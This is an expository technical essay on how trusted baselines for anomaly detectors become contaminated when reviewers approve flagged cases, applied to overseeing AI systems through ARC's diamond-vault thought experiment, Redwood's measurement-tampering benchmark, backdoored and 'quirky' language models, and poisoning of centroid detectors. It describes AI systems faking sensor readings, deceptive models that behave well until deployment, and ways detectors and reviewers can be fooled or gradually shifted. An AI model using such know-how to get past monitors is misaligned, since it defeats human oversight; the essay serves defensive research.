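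Many of these alerts resemble the vault's inspection. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) calls them benign triggers, meaning that the detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. An analyst can confirm this only by checking the local circumstances. An analyst short of time may skip the check and approve the alert because similar ones were harmless, which raises both a and e.

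Advice from software can also influence a reviewer's decision. Radiologists sometimes use software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. *The message matters* reports that changes to the software's yes-or-no recommendations affect how well people detect cancer when it is rare. This is limited evidence about deference, but it suggests that operators should test reviewers with the same advice they will see at work. Seeing the same recommendation may also lead two reviewers to make the same mistakes.

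### AI models as reviewers

Operators with too many alerts may use a language model for the first review. Results in recent tests vary widely. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on alerts from two public collections of network traffic. Claude-4.5-Sonnet recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of 50 false alarms in the first collection. It recognised 4 of 5 attacks and 27 of 30 false alarms in the second.

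These samples are too small to establish a low error rate. A model that wrongly clears 6 percent of attacks would have about a 5 percent chance of getting 50 out of 50 right, and missing one attack out of five is compatible with almost any plausible error rate for a reviewer. Half the alerts in the first collection were attacks, which is far from typical for a security centre.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a much worse result. Its language model reviewed alerts from an intrusion detector and selected the ones an analyst should see. The researchers scored 114 alerts from a day and a half, of which 65 contained an attack. The model was given at most 25 events from each alert. For 59 of the 65 attack alerts, those events included part of the attack.

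The model closed about 90 percent of the false alarms, reducing them from 32.7 a day to about 3. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. Some of those attacks stayed in the analysts' queue because they had another alert that was still open, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detector had found disappeared from it.

The researchers did not add the closed alerts to a baseline. If they had, at least 32 to 41 percent of the added alerts would have contained an attack. This share is high partly because more than half of all the alerts were real. If only 1 percent of flagged cases were tampered with and the error rates stayed the same, the formula would give a share of 0.4 to 0.6 percent, about four or five times the figure for the vault's human reviewers. Closing an alert by mistake can mean missing one attack, but adding it to the baseline could also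 hide later attacks of the same kind.

### What contamination does to detection

Once tampered cases are in the baseline, the detector learns from a mixture. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, write the density of the contaminated data as

f±(x) = ε f⁻(x) + (1 − ε) f⁺(x),

where ε is the contamination and f⁻ and f⁺ are the densities of abnormal and normal cases. They note that most studies test values of ε between 0 and 20 percent, so the vault's 0.11 percent is near the bottom of the range.

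The overall share of tampered cases can be misleading, however, because they may be concentrated where normal cases hardly ever occur. If some kind of tampering is 10,000 times as common among tampered cases as among normal ones, a contamination of 0.11 percent makes that kind look about 12 times as normal as it should. The detector would mainly get worse at catching that kind of tampering. This fits the backdoor experiment by Keenan and colleagues, in which contaminating the reference samples with one trigger mainly weakened detection of that same trigger.

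Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured the effect of different amounts of contamination. In a model-extraction attack, somebody sends a hosted language model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. A single query often looks harmless, so the detector examines windows of 1,500 queries at a time. It converts each query into a vector and compares the window with samples of known benign traffic using the maximum mean discrepancy,

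MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here k measures how similar two queries are, x and x′ are different queries from the benign sample, and y and y′ are different queries from the new window. The result is close to zero when queries are as similar to those in the other set as to those in their own. To set the threshold, the program compares pairs of benign samples and takes the 95th percentile of the results.

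Liu and colleagues then mixed attack queries into the benign reference data and set the threshold again. The table shows the percentage of windows that the detector flagged, averaged over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic.

| Contamination of the reference data | Benign windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries | Windows with only attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
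| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 | 100 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 | 100 |

The definition of MMD explains this pattern. If a share w of the window and a share ε of the reference data are attack queries, then apart from sampling noise

MMD² = (w − ε)² D²,

where D² is the discrepancy between pure attack traffic and pure benign traffic. The detector therefore responds to the difference between the two shares. When both are 5 percent, the window matches the reference data and the detector flags almost nothing. A benign window is then exactly as far from the reference data as a window with 10 percent attack queries, and the detector flags them at similar rates, 62.7 and 57.4 percent.

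At 1 percent contamination, the discrepancy for a window with 5 percent attack queries falls from 0.0025D² to 0.0016D². This 36 percent drop is enough to halve detection because many of these windows were only just above the threshold. The discrepancy for windows with 10 percent attack queries falls by 19 percent but mostly stays above the threshold.

An operator would probably not notice contamination at 1 percent, because false alarms stay at 1.1 percent and a test with pure attack traffic still gives a perfect score. The damage appears only in tests with diluted attacks. At 5 percent contamination, there are so many false alarms that the operator would easily see something was wrong.

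The researchers ran the experiment with one set of random choices and inserted the attack queries directly, without a reviewer. Mistaken approvals would contaminate 1 percent of the vault only under conditions like those in the last two rows of the first table, where tampering is much more common among flagged cases or reviewers cannot recognise it.

### Conformal tests with contaminated references

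Conformal outlier tests set the threshold by comparing a new case's score with the scores of n reference cases. They compute

p̂ = (1 + the number of reference cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and flag the new case if p̂ is no greater than a chosen limit α. If the reference cases and the new benign cases come independently from the same source, the false alarm rate is at most α.

With 999 reference cases and α = 1 percent, the test flags a new case only if no more than nine reference cases score at least as high. If ten of the references, about 1 percent, are tampered and all score higher than a thief's latest swap, the swap has a p̂ of at least 0.011. The test then cannot flag it, even if it scores higher than every benign reference.

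Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this. With n₀ benign and n₁ abnormal reference cases, the false alarm rate is at most

α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of abnormal reference cases that score at or below the test's threshold. If the detector is reasonably good, most abnormal cases score above it and F is small. The false alarm rate then falls below α, and the test also catches fewer real outliers. For example, with 990 benign and ten abnormal references, α = 2 percent and F = 0, the false alarm rate is at most about 1 percent.

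The result reverses if F is larger than 1 − α, meaning that abnormal references tend to score lower than normal ones. False alarms can then exceed the limit. Bashari and colleagues consider this uncommon unless someone deliberately chooses the abnormal cases. A case mistakenly approved for the vault had a high score when the detector flagged it, so it should at first make the test less likely to raise alarms.

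Correct approvals can have the same effect, because the formula counts scores regardless of labels. If the ten high-scoring references were genuine inspections, the test would still miss the thief's swap. The guarantee also requires a random sample of normal activity, and cases added after an alarm are not one. Operators could train the detector on approved cases and set the threshold with a separate random sample of benign cases.

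Bashari and colleagues propose a way to clean the reference set using few labels. Reviewers examine the m highest-scoring references and remove only those that turn out to be abnormal. The researchers tested this with 50 labels on six image collections. The table shows the results for α = 1 percent, with detection relative to the uncleaned set.

| Contamination | False alarms, uncleaned set | Detection with a perfectly clean set | Detection after 50 labels | False alarms if the program deletes high scores without labels |
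|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times | 1.52 times | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times | 1.79 times | 3.6% |

At 5 percent contamination, the detector found almost twice as many outliers with a perfectly clean reference set as with the uncleaned one, and using 50 labels recovered most of the difference. Deleting the highest-scoring cases without reviewing them also removes unusual but harmless ones. The remaining references then vary less than normal activity does, which explains the excess false alarms in the last column.

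The same 50 labels were useless when the researchers applied them to a random sample and kept only its normal cases as references. With at most 50 references, p̂ cannot be lower than 1/51, or about 2 percent, so a test with a limit of 1 percent never flags anything. Targeted labelling works better because it keeps the large reference set and uses the labels where outliers are most likely. The proof for targeted labelling requires m to be no more than α(n + 1), so 50 labels at α = 1 percent require at least 4,999 references.

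A reviewer has already approved every absorbed case, so if the vault's operators ask the same reviewer to look at the same evidence again, the reviewer may only repeat the mistake. Also, if the detector has learned from an absorbed theft, that theft may no longer have one of the highest scores. The operators could avoid this second problem by scoring the references with a detector built only from the frozen core.

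### One wrong label in a small memory bank

A mistaken approval does the most damage when the baseline is small. In the factory trial, the bank built from ten images had 78 patches. Abbas and colleagues point out that one defective item labelled "normal" can add up to 784 patches. That many new patches would make up 91 percent of the small bank, but at most about 6.5 percent of a bank at its limit of 12,000 patches.

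Most of those patches may be harmless, since a toothbrush with one bent bristle looks normal everywhere else. But the few that show the defect can be enough to hide the next one. The detector averages over nine neighbours, and nine patches cover only a little more than 1 percent of the image, so a defect of that size could supply all nine neighbours for a similar defect in the same product. This can also happen in a large bank, although there the approval changes a smaller part of what the detector accepts.

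The trial used a simulated reviewer that was always right, so it did not measure how much a single wrong label reduces accuracy. Abbas and colleagues recommend a live trial to measure how often reviewers err before a factory relies on a small bank.

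## When the reviewer sees only measurements that may have been tampered with

A factory can find out how often its reviewers err, because someone can take a doubtful toothbrush off the line and examine it. A bent bristle also shows in the photograph. A successful theft from the vault leaves no such mark on the footage, because the thief has made the footage show the diamond still in place. A reviewer who has only the footage and the sensor readings must judge whether a theft occurred from measurements that the thief controlled.

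### When tampered and honest cases look the same

The formula for contamination is simpler in terms of odds. If p is the tampered share of flagged cases, and reviewers approve tampered cases at rate e and benign ones at rate a, then among approved cases

odds of tampering = [p/(1 − p)] × (e/a).

A review reduces contamination only if e is smaller than a, as in the earlier example, where it cut the tampered share from 1 percent to 0.11 percent. If tampered and honest cases look identical, e/a is 1, so the review adds no information and the share stays at 1 percent.

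Stricter reviewers would not lower the share of tampered cases among those admitted. If they approve half of all flagged cases instead of 95 percent, they admit 5 tampered cases per 1,000 flagged instead of 9.5, but they also reject about half of the benign ones, so the share stays at 1 percent. A second reviewer with independent errors would cut the share about tenfold in the earlier example, but has no effect on it here.

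Reviewers will probably be able to see some of the tampering. Suppose a fifth of tampered cases look just like honest ones, and reviewers approve 10 percent of the rest. Then e is 27 percent, about 0.29 percent of absorbed cases are tampered, and the cases that look honest account for 70 percent of the mistaken approvals. Training a system to get good measurements can make such cases more common because, as Roger and colleagues point out, it favours actions that leave no evidence of tampering. The system's output may then consist largely of genuine successes and complete tampering, with few failed attempts at tampering to learn from.

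The operators can't measure e from the same footage either. If reviewers label a held-out set by watching the footage, they will label a perfect theft "benign", and approving the theft will count as correct in a later test against those labels. Replacing the reviewer with a language model may not help. Roger and colleagues expect that a model asked whether the diamond is there would tend to say what people would believe, because its training text contains no answers to that question that required superhuman understanding.

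A mechanistic detector flags a case because the model processed it in an unusual way, and the thief may not have controlled that alarm. Clean footage isn't evidence against the alarm, because a harmless new case and a successful theft both produce clean footage. A reviewer who approves the case because the footage looks fine ignores the only evidence that might have distinguished the two.

### Retraining on the flagged case

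The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested responding to an alarm by retraining the model. It imagines a model that predicts videos accurately during training only because accuracy keeps it in use, and that gives deliberately false predictions once deployed. If a detector flags a false prediction, the operators can shut the system down and retrain it on that datapoint so that it stops producing such cases. Absorbing the datapoint into the trusted baseline would instead stop the detector from flagging them.

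ARC warns that in some high-stakes settings even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and that people may be unable to supervise the flagged datapoint adequately. The second caveat applies to the vault. If a reviewer rates a theft "diamond safe", retraining on that rating rewards the theft, and if the reviewer rates an honest inspection "stolen", retraining discourages inspections. Retraining therefore needs a correct label as much as absorption does.

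When nobody can supply a label, the operators can keep the case out of both the baseline and the training data. The next similar case will raise another alarm, but neither the detector nor the model will have learned from a guess. ARC also describes using the detector earlier, when the system is choosing a plan. The system would select only plans whose predicted footage shows a safe diamond and has no plausible abnormal cause. This avoids the theft without a label, but it also rules out the honest inspection.

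### How the normal reason widens

As long as the baseline contains only cases in which the diamond stayed on its pedestal, the normal explanation for footage of the diamond is that it stayed there. Suppose a reviewer then approves a case in which a thief had put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The best explanation of the enlarged baseline is now "the diamond stayed, or somebody put a photograph of it in front of the camera", and the next photograph can fit that explanation.

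ARC did not discuss absorption, but its proposed rule for rare bad explanations indicates how many mistakes this would take. Suppose the diamond can appear safe in N separate ways, with probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted distribution. Nobody knows which of these ways are tampering, but the operators believe that tampering accounts for no more than a small share ε of the total. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

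Σ pₖ (over k in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

For each new case, the detector looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the footage, and treats the case as abnormal if that set fails to explain it. In this simple version, a reason counts as normal only if its share of the total is greater than ε, because otherwise the detector can leave it out.

With 1,000 original cases and ε at 0.5 percent, the operators could add five photograph cases to the baseline and still get an alarm for the sixth, since five cases make up only 0.498 percent of the baseline. Adding the sixth raises the share to 0.596 percent. Every plausibly good set must then include a photograph case, so later thieves can use a photograph without triggering an alarm. Inspections also need six approvals before they pass, because the rule counts cases without distinguishing honest ones from tampered ones.

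A larger ε protects better against mistakes but requires more repetitions of each honest routine. ε has to exceed the tampered share of the baseline. In the vault example, that share approaches 1 percent if reviewers cannot recognise tampering and absorbed cases come to dominate the baseline. With ε above 1 percent, the detector would flag every honest routine that makes up less than 1 percent of the baseline. In ARC's extreme example, ε is only one in a billion, but a billion equally common mechanisms make the diamond appear stable. The rule then cannot distinguish any one of them from tampering, even though all are harmless and none is new.

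How the detector divides an explanation into reasons also matters a lot. If it could split them without limit, each case would have its own reason, and the detector would flag everything.

Nobody can yet compute such explanations for a large model, but Keenan and colleagues tested a statistical counterpart, contaminated reference sets. The table gives the AUROC for detecting a trigger blended faintly into an image, with two ways of combining the correlations.

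| Triggered share of the reference set | Same trigger, average of all correlations | Same trigger, highest class average | Different trigger, average of all correlations | Different trigger, highest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.983 | 0.997 |

When the score was the highest class average, the chance that a triggered image looked more normal than a clean one rose from 0.3 percent to 12.2 percent once 5 percent of the reference set had the same trigger. This score did better than the other on a clean reference set but worse on a badly contaminated one, perhaps because the triggered images were concentrated in one class. At 1 percent contamination, the figure for indistinguishable cases in the vault, the damage was small. But the researchers inserted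 the images directly, with no alarm and no reviewer, and an image trigger is a much simpler anomaly than a faked vault.

### The dispute over separability

Adding reviewed cases to the trusted baseline would be safer if the detector itself could distinguish legitimate new behavior from tampering. In the LessWrong post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" can make this distinction. Suppose the trusted cases involve no nanobots, and then a robber sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. The researcher finds it hard to believe that one boundary could classify tampered cameras as abnormal and this battle, which relies on new physics, as normal.

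The author and colleagues at ARC agreed that something as exotic as the nanobots would probably cause a false alarm, but they disagreed about how often false alarms would happen. The author expected one whenever a robber brought a slightly different drilling machine, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. The author concedes that the disagreement may not mean much, because nobody has a working algorithm that could settle it.

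The drill matters more than the nanobots for a growing baseline. If the author is right, reviewers will face a steady stream of cases that are new in small ways, and each approval will cover little beyond cases of the same kind. Operators could accept this if reviewers could recognise tampering, since reviewers decide which cases join the baseline. The objection is most serious when neither the detector nor the reviewer can tell tampering from a harmless new case.

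The post raises a related doubt about a system that behaves well only to gain power later. When it turns on its operators, it is arguably acting for the reason it always had. It may also have done small harmful things during training that nobody noticed. If so, the original baseline already contains some of the behaviour that the detector should flag. ARC hopes the detector can tell the two cases apart by what makes the outputs vary. During training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with its strategy. The post's author never understood why ARC expected there to be a usable distinction, and no experiment described here tests whether there is one.

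### What half-finished tampering leaves behind

ARC's later proposal distinguishes tampering from honest work without relying on novelty. It would use the prediction model to predict what the sensors would show if only part of a plan were carried out, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of tampering. Suppose a thief takes the diamond, feeds old footage to the camera and puts a weight on the pressure plate. If the thief skips either of the last two steps, the camera and the plate will disagree about whether the diamond is there. Suppose instead that an AI system protects the diamond by locking a door and calling a guard. If it skips either step, a thief may succeed, but the camera and the plate will still agree.

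The vault's inspection should pass this test, because if the guard lifts the diamond and never puts it back, the camera and the plate both show that it is missing. The nanobot battle should pass too, because if the defence is incomplete, the diamond is lost but the sensor readings still agree.

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research make the same argument and develop ARC's two-sensor idea that honest readings have a common cause. They imagine Rob the Robot, who understands how the prediction model works on trusted cases but knows nothing else about diamonds. Rob traces how the model reached its prediction for one sensor, then tries to deduce its predictions for the others. He can do this in an honest case because he finds where the model computes whether a diamond is present. In a tampered case, the model reaches a positive prediction for the first sensor in a way he doesn't recognize,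 so he can't deduce the rest.

Both arguments could also apply to honest cases unlike any in the baseline, which makes them a real answer to the nanobot objection. But neither is a working method, and the post's author lists several problems:

- Nobody knows how to remove steps from a plan when a model has written it in a form that people can't read. Adding random noise to the plan or to the model's activations might reveal inconsistencies, and the author supports such experiments, but sees little connection with ARC's theory of explanations.
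- Testing every part of a plan takes too long. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion possible subsets, although the author expects that an efficient search could avoid most of them.
- The system might hire people to do the tampering, or build another AI system to do it. Half of a hiring process probably produces no tampering at all, so the sensors would still agree.
- A robber may tamper too. If the system honestly defends both cameras and the test removes one of those defences, the robber takes over that camera and the picture becomes inconsistent. The test then flags the honest defence.

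ARC accepts that the last problem is a weakness and has no solution. To handle hired helpers, ARC might remove parts of the explanation instead of physical steps. The author does not understand how this would work. An honest explanation may include the fact that gravity is constant, and it is unclear whether the predicted sensor readings would still agree if that fact were removed.

Roger and colleagues are also unsure whether the idea of a failed attempt is fully coherent, and they allow that some kinds of tampering may never leave evidence. In the vault, for example, a thief could use a single fake stone with the right look and weight. If the thief forgets to put it down, both sensors show that the diamond is gone. The difference must also exist inside the prediction model, since operators can examine nothing else in detail, and the model may handle unfamiliar cases with entirely different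 mechanisms.

### Redwood's benchmark

To test such ideas, Roger and colleagues built four datasets, including the vault programs described earlier. Each has a trusted set, which contains only cases whose measurements are correct, and an untrusted set, which mixes genuine successes with fake ones, where every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one. This is close to the reviewer's problem because every measurement in both cases is positive.

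In the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. It also predicted what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records, and judged separately whether the account really held the money. In one fake success, the system forges the website and sends the auditor a deceptive email. To make honest stories hard to recognise, the researchers included some in which the system earns its profit through hacking or identity theft, which sounds like tampering but does put real money in the account.

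The task in the third dataset is to determine whether a text meets a condition, but edits made for other reasons can also change the measurements. The fourth dataset contains short programs and their tests. One program is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first, and it still passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

For each dataset, the researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways of reading the true outcome from its activations without labelled examples of tampering. One method trains a probe to separate untrusted cases whose measurements disagree from cases whose measurements agree, on the theory that tampering with all the measurements resembles tampering with only some of them. Another, closer to ordinary anomaly detection, trains a probe to separate trusted successes from all apparent successes among the untrusted cases,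 in the hope that fake successes will look more unusual than genuine ones.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. The probe trained on disagreements did best on the stories and also beat the simple baselines on the text conditions. No method beat the simplest baselines on the program tests. The paper contradicts itself about how close the best methods came to a probe trained on the true outcomes. Its results section says that none came close on either the vault or the stories, while its discussion says that some almost matched it on both.

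The failures partly fit the argument about half-finished tampering. In the third and fourth datasets, disagreement between measurements is weak evidence of tampering, since an innocent programming mistake can also make some tests fail and others pass. But the language model also predicted the test results poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests compared with 0.97 for vault readings, so the program result may be due mostly to a weak predictor.

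Relying on trusted cases alone can produce a detector that does worse than chance. Some probes trained on the trusted stories, which were simple and honest, scored well below 0.5 on complicated stories, meaning they ranked fake successes above genuine ones.

For the vault test, Roger and colleagues also removed programs from the validation set if the diamond was safe but at least one reading would have been positive even without the diamond. These programs made up half of the generated data. In such a program, somebody may have disabled a sensor while the diamond is still in the vault. A reviewer who checks only the diamond would approve the program, and the baseline would then include a case with a disabled sensor. The researchers also used fixed examples, so no system was learning to evade their methods.

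### Tests with quirky language models

Evidence also comes from the models trained to answer correctly for "Alice" and by a faulty rule for "Bob", where the anomaly is a different way of reaching an answer, with no attempt to fool anyone. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 question sets. They trained probes on easy Alice questions, fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs on those questions, and used the Mahalanobis distance to separate hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones, which were new to the detector but not anomalous. The average AUROC was 0.95 with the best probes. With one common type of probe, the AUROC was 1.00 on four arithmetic tasks and 0.78 on questions about book authors, where the models had barely learned Bob's rule.

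EleutherAI, the research group behind these models, later found that the same method did significantly worse when the prompts used many names. The two-name prompts had allowed the shortcut described earlier, so the 2023 figure probably overstated the method's performance.

Johnston and colleagues used varied names in the 2025 experiments described earlier, in which the Mahalanobis score averaged about 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores varied widely between tasks. The mean AUROC across all the detectors they tried on Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but 0.53 on review sentiment and 0.49 on city populations, no better than guessing. Llama had learned the faulty rule on both of these last two tasks, so there was something to detect. A flaw in the data may partly explain the population result, since the correct answer was always "true" for the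 easy questions and never for the hard ones.

In their experiments, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral did slightly better when Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer (0.83) than when they gave different ones (0.79). A reviewer who saw only the answers could not have separated the cases in the first group at all. The detector could to some degree, so internal evidence can help when the outputs are identical.

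The figures above come from detectors that had only the trusted cases. A different method, which also had access to the unlabelled test cases as a group, reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Operators might therefore benefit from holding flagged cases and analysing them together before approving any. EleutherAI notes that this should work best when many anomalies share one mechanism, as Bob's answers do. It may not help if every anomaly is of a new kind.

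EleutherAI's plots also show that, to work well, absorption would need harmless variation and anomalies to lie along different directions. In a middle layer of the model trained on city populations, the main direction of variation separated Alice's answers from Bob's, and the second separated easy questions from hard ones. If operators absorbed approved hard questions there, the Gaussian baseline would stretch mainly along the second direction and stay sensitive along the first. For review sentiment, the plots of a middle layer showed no separation between normal and anomalous answers, so absorbing approved cases might make the detector accept both.

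In 2026, Keenan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.0 on the addition task when they applied their attribution method to a batch of cases. The new Alice questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the test included few harmless cases that were unlike them. For their backdoor tests, they trained one language model to misbehave when a user's biography described a software engineer, and another to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaved. Attribution scored 0.98 and 1.00 on these, compared with 0.55 and 0.66 for the Mahalanobis distance. These tests have the same limitation, because the harmless prompts came from the same source as the trusted ones.

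The method also flags harmless but unfamiliar images. With ordinary photographs as the trusted cases, it ranked images from other collections as more anomalous about 87 to 90 percent of the time. But in another test, when the researchers grouped clean, triggered, deliberately distorted and unfamiliar images by their correlations with one another, the unfamiliar images formed clusters far from the other three kinds. Grouping a batch this way might help a reviewer see that a flagged case is new but not a kind of anomaly that operators already know.

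None of these experiments covers the whole process, in which a detector flags a case, a reviewer judges it from measurements that may be false, the operators add it to the trusted baseline, and a later test counts the tampering that the detector misses. The experiment with the contaminated reference set comes closest, but it covers only the last two steps.

### Evidence that the thief did not prepare

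A reviewer can reduce contamination with any check that honest cases pass more often than tampered ones. Suppose reviewers cannot tell the cases apart from footage, but an appraiser of their own choosing passes 99 percent of real diamonds and 5 percent of fakes. The tampered share of cases added to the baseline then falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. If a fifth of thieves bring a fake good enough to pass as often as a real diamond, the share is about 0.24 percent. The benefit of the new check depends on how often the same thief can defeat both it and the footage.

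The most direct way to check that a diamond is still in its vault is to go and look. But a visit shows only the state of the vault at that moment, so a thief could take the diamond and return it before the inspector arrives. Physical inspection is also expensive, and it works only if people can recognise the outcome they want. In an example from Roger and colleagues, an AI system that runs a power plant could fake its output by reselling electricity it had bought or by hacking the meters, but someone could in principle check that the plant is generating power. They contrast this with research on AI alignment. If people can judge such research only once a full solution exists, inspecting the intermediate work will not reveal that a system is deliberately doing it badly.

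Later outcomes can expose tampering that no immediate check would catch. The stolen diamond may turn up at a dealer's, or a program that passed its tests may fail in use. For training, Roger and colleagues think people would usually need to judge an action within about a week. Absorption has no such deadline, so the vault's operators could leave an inspection out of the baseline for six months and accept the repeated alarms. But a good fake may sit in the vault for years, and six months without signs of tampering is weak evidence that none occurred if nobody had reason to look.

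A sensor that the system has no information about would give evidence that it could not have planned for. The operators might hide a second scale under the floor and consult it only after an alarm. The thief may still defeat it by accident, since a fake with the right weight fools every scale. Secrecy can also stop working if the developer retrains the system on verdicts that depend on the hidden scale, because the training favours whatever passes the scale's check, even if nobody ever mentions the scale. Roger and colleagues kept labelled tampering out of their trusted sets partly because such labels would have to come from an extra measurement, and they wanted methods that still work when an AI system can fool that measurement too.

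Operators may also have a slower model they trust. ARC often studies a version of the problem in which such a model can do the same tasks, so an anomaly is a case where the fast model's answer differs from the slow one's. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* expresses pessimism about predicting these differences without running the slow model. With only a few flagged cases, a reviewer could run the slow model on each. It would miss tampering whenever it relied on the same false footage, and it cannot help with tasks that only the fast model can do.

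The reviewer's remaining source of evidence is the inside of the monitored model. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions that the models answered truthfully, then used them to recover the correct answers to hard questions while the models followed Bob's rule. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers to hard Alice questions. The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output instead of the truth, and from such a probe the vault's reviewer would learn only that the footage will look good.

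A second internal detector is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the one that raised the alarm. Across tasks and layers, Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector's performance correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with that of two other activation detectors, but at 0.60 with that of an attribution detector, which uses the estimated effects of changing parts of the network. Keenan and colleagues suggest checking every case with an activation detector and using attribution only on those it flags, because attribution took about 12 seconds per case on a small language model and the activation detector took about 0.1 seconds. However, if both detectors use the same expanded baseline, one mistaken approval can weaken both, so the second detector should use only the frozen core.

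## How a run of small approvals moves the baseline

In each mistake described so far, a reviewer approved a case that a better-informed reviewer would have rejected. A baseline can also move a long way through approvals that all look reasonable at the time.

Suppose the vault's detector measures how long the diamond spends off its pedestal and flags any inspection that lasts over 15 seconds longer than the longest one in the baseline. The first approved inspection took one minute. The next takes 80 seconds because the appraiser has brought a second instrument, so the reviewer approves it. If every later inspection also runs 20 seconds longer than the one before, each for a good reason, the absence grows to five minutes after twelve such approvals. A reviewer would probably have rejected a five-minute absence in the first month, because that is long enough to swap the stone, but now the detector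 doesn't flag it. This can happen without a thief's involvement, although a thief who needs five minutes will benefit.

This detector compares each inspection with the closest trusted case, so its baseline would move just as fast with 10,000 other cases in it as with 100. The baseline moves more slowly if the detector compares new cases with an average, and there are exact limits on the difference in speed.

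### How far additions can move an average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived these limits for a detector that stores the centre c of its n trusted cases and flags a new case x when

‖x − c‖ > r,

that is, when x lies more than a fixed radius r from the centre. Their detector has no reviewer. It adds every new case that falls inside the boundary and discards every case that it flags. Somebody who can send it data may therefore be able to shift the centre until a case that it used to flag falls inside. Kloft and Laskov assume that this person knows the detector and its current state, so their results describe the worst case.

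They measure the movement after i additions as

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

where c₀ is the original centre, cᵢ is the current one, and a is the direction from the original centre to the case that somebody wants the detector to accept. D is a distance in radii. A case that lies 1.2 radii from the original centre in that direction passes once D reaches 0.2.

An accepted case lies at most one radius from the current centre. If the baseline keeps every case, the k-th addition is one of n + k cases and can move the centre by at most 1/(n + k) radii. Adding up these steps gives

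D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If each new case replaces an old one, the baseline stays at n cases and every addition can move the centre by a full 1/n, so the worst case is

D = i/n.

This second result is exact when the detector subtracts the current average instead of a particular old case, and holds on average when it removes a random old case. Kloft and Laskov argue that removing the oldest case gives a similar result.

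The table shows how many hostile additions, meaning cases that somebody has prepared in order to shift the centre, a given movement requires.

| Movement of the centre | Additions if the baseline keeps all cases | Additions if new cases replace old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 0.20n | 0.18n |
| 0.5 radii | 0.65n | 0.5n |
| 1 radius | 1.7n | n |
| 2 radii | 6.4n | 2n |
| 3 radii | 19.1n | 3n |

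Keeping every case in the baseline makes it much harder to move the baseline far, because each addition counts for less than the one before, but it makes almost no difference to small movements.

Keeping every case also makes recovery slower. Suppose hostile cases move the centre by half a radius and then stop, and the honest cases added afterwards average out at the original centre. A baseline of constant size n loses half of the displacement after about 0.69n honest additions. A baseline that keeps every case has grown from n to 1.65n cases by the time the hostile ones stop, and needs another 1.65n honest additions to halve the displacement. Operators who keep every case therefore have more reason to find and remove the bad ones.

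Kloft and Laskov consider keeping every old case impractical because the detector then adapts too slowly when normal activity changes. They tested a compromise that removes the old case most similar to the new one, which might preserve variety. In simulations with 100 starting cases, this rule limited the centre's movement about as well as keeping every case when each case had only two features. With 100 features, the centre moved faster than it would have if the detector had subtracted the average. A model's activations at one layer can have thousands of features, so this rule would probably be a poor choice for a mechanistic detector.

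These limits don't apply to a detector that also relearns its radius. Kloft and Laskov keep r fixed partly because an attacker could target a learned radius too. The Gaussian detector described earlier recalculates its spread after each approval, so its boundary can widen as well as move.

### When most of the additions are honest

In practice a deployed detector also receives honest cases, which pull the centre back. Let v be the share of additions that are hostile, and suppose that new cases replace old ones and that honest cases still average out at the original centre. A hostile addition moves the centre by at most 1/n. An honest one pulls it back by D/n on average, since the further the centre has moved, the further behind it the honest cases lie. The expected change per addition is therefore at most

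[v − (1 − v)D] / n.

This reaches zero when

D = v/(1 − v),

and the expected displacement never exceeds that value, however long the additions continue. With 5 percent of additions hostile, the ceiling is 0.053 radii. It is 0.25 radii with 20 percent and a full radius with 50 percent. The centre approaches its ceiling fairly quickly. With a 5 percent share, it has covered about 61 percent of the distance after n additions of both kinds and 99 percent after 5n.

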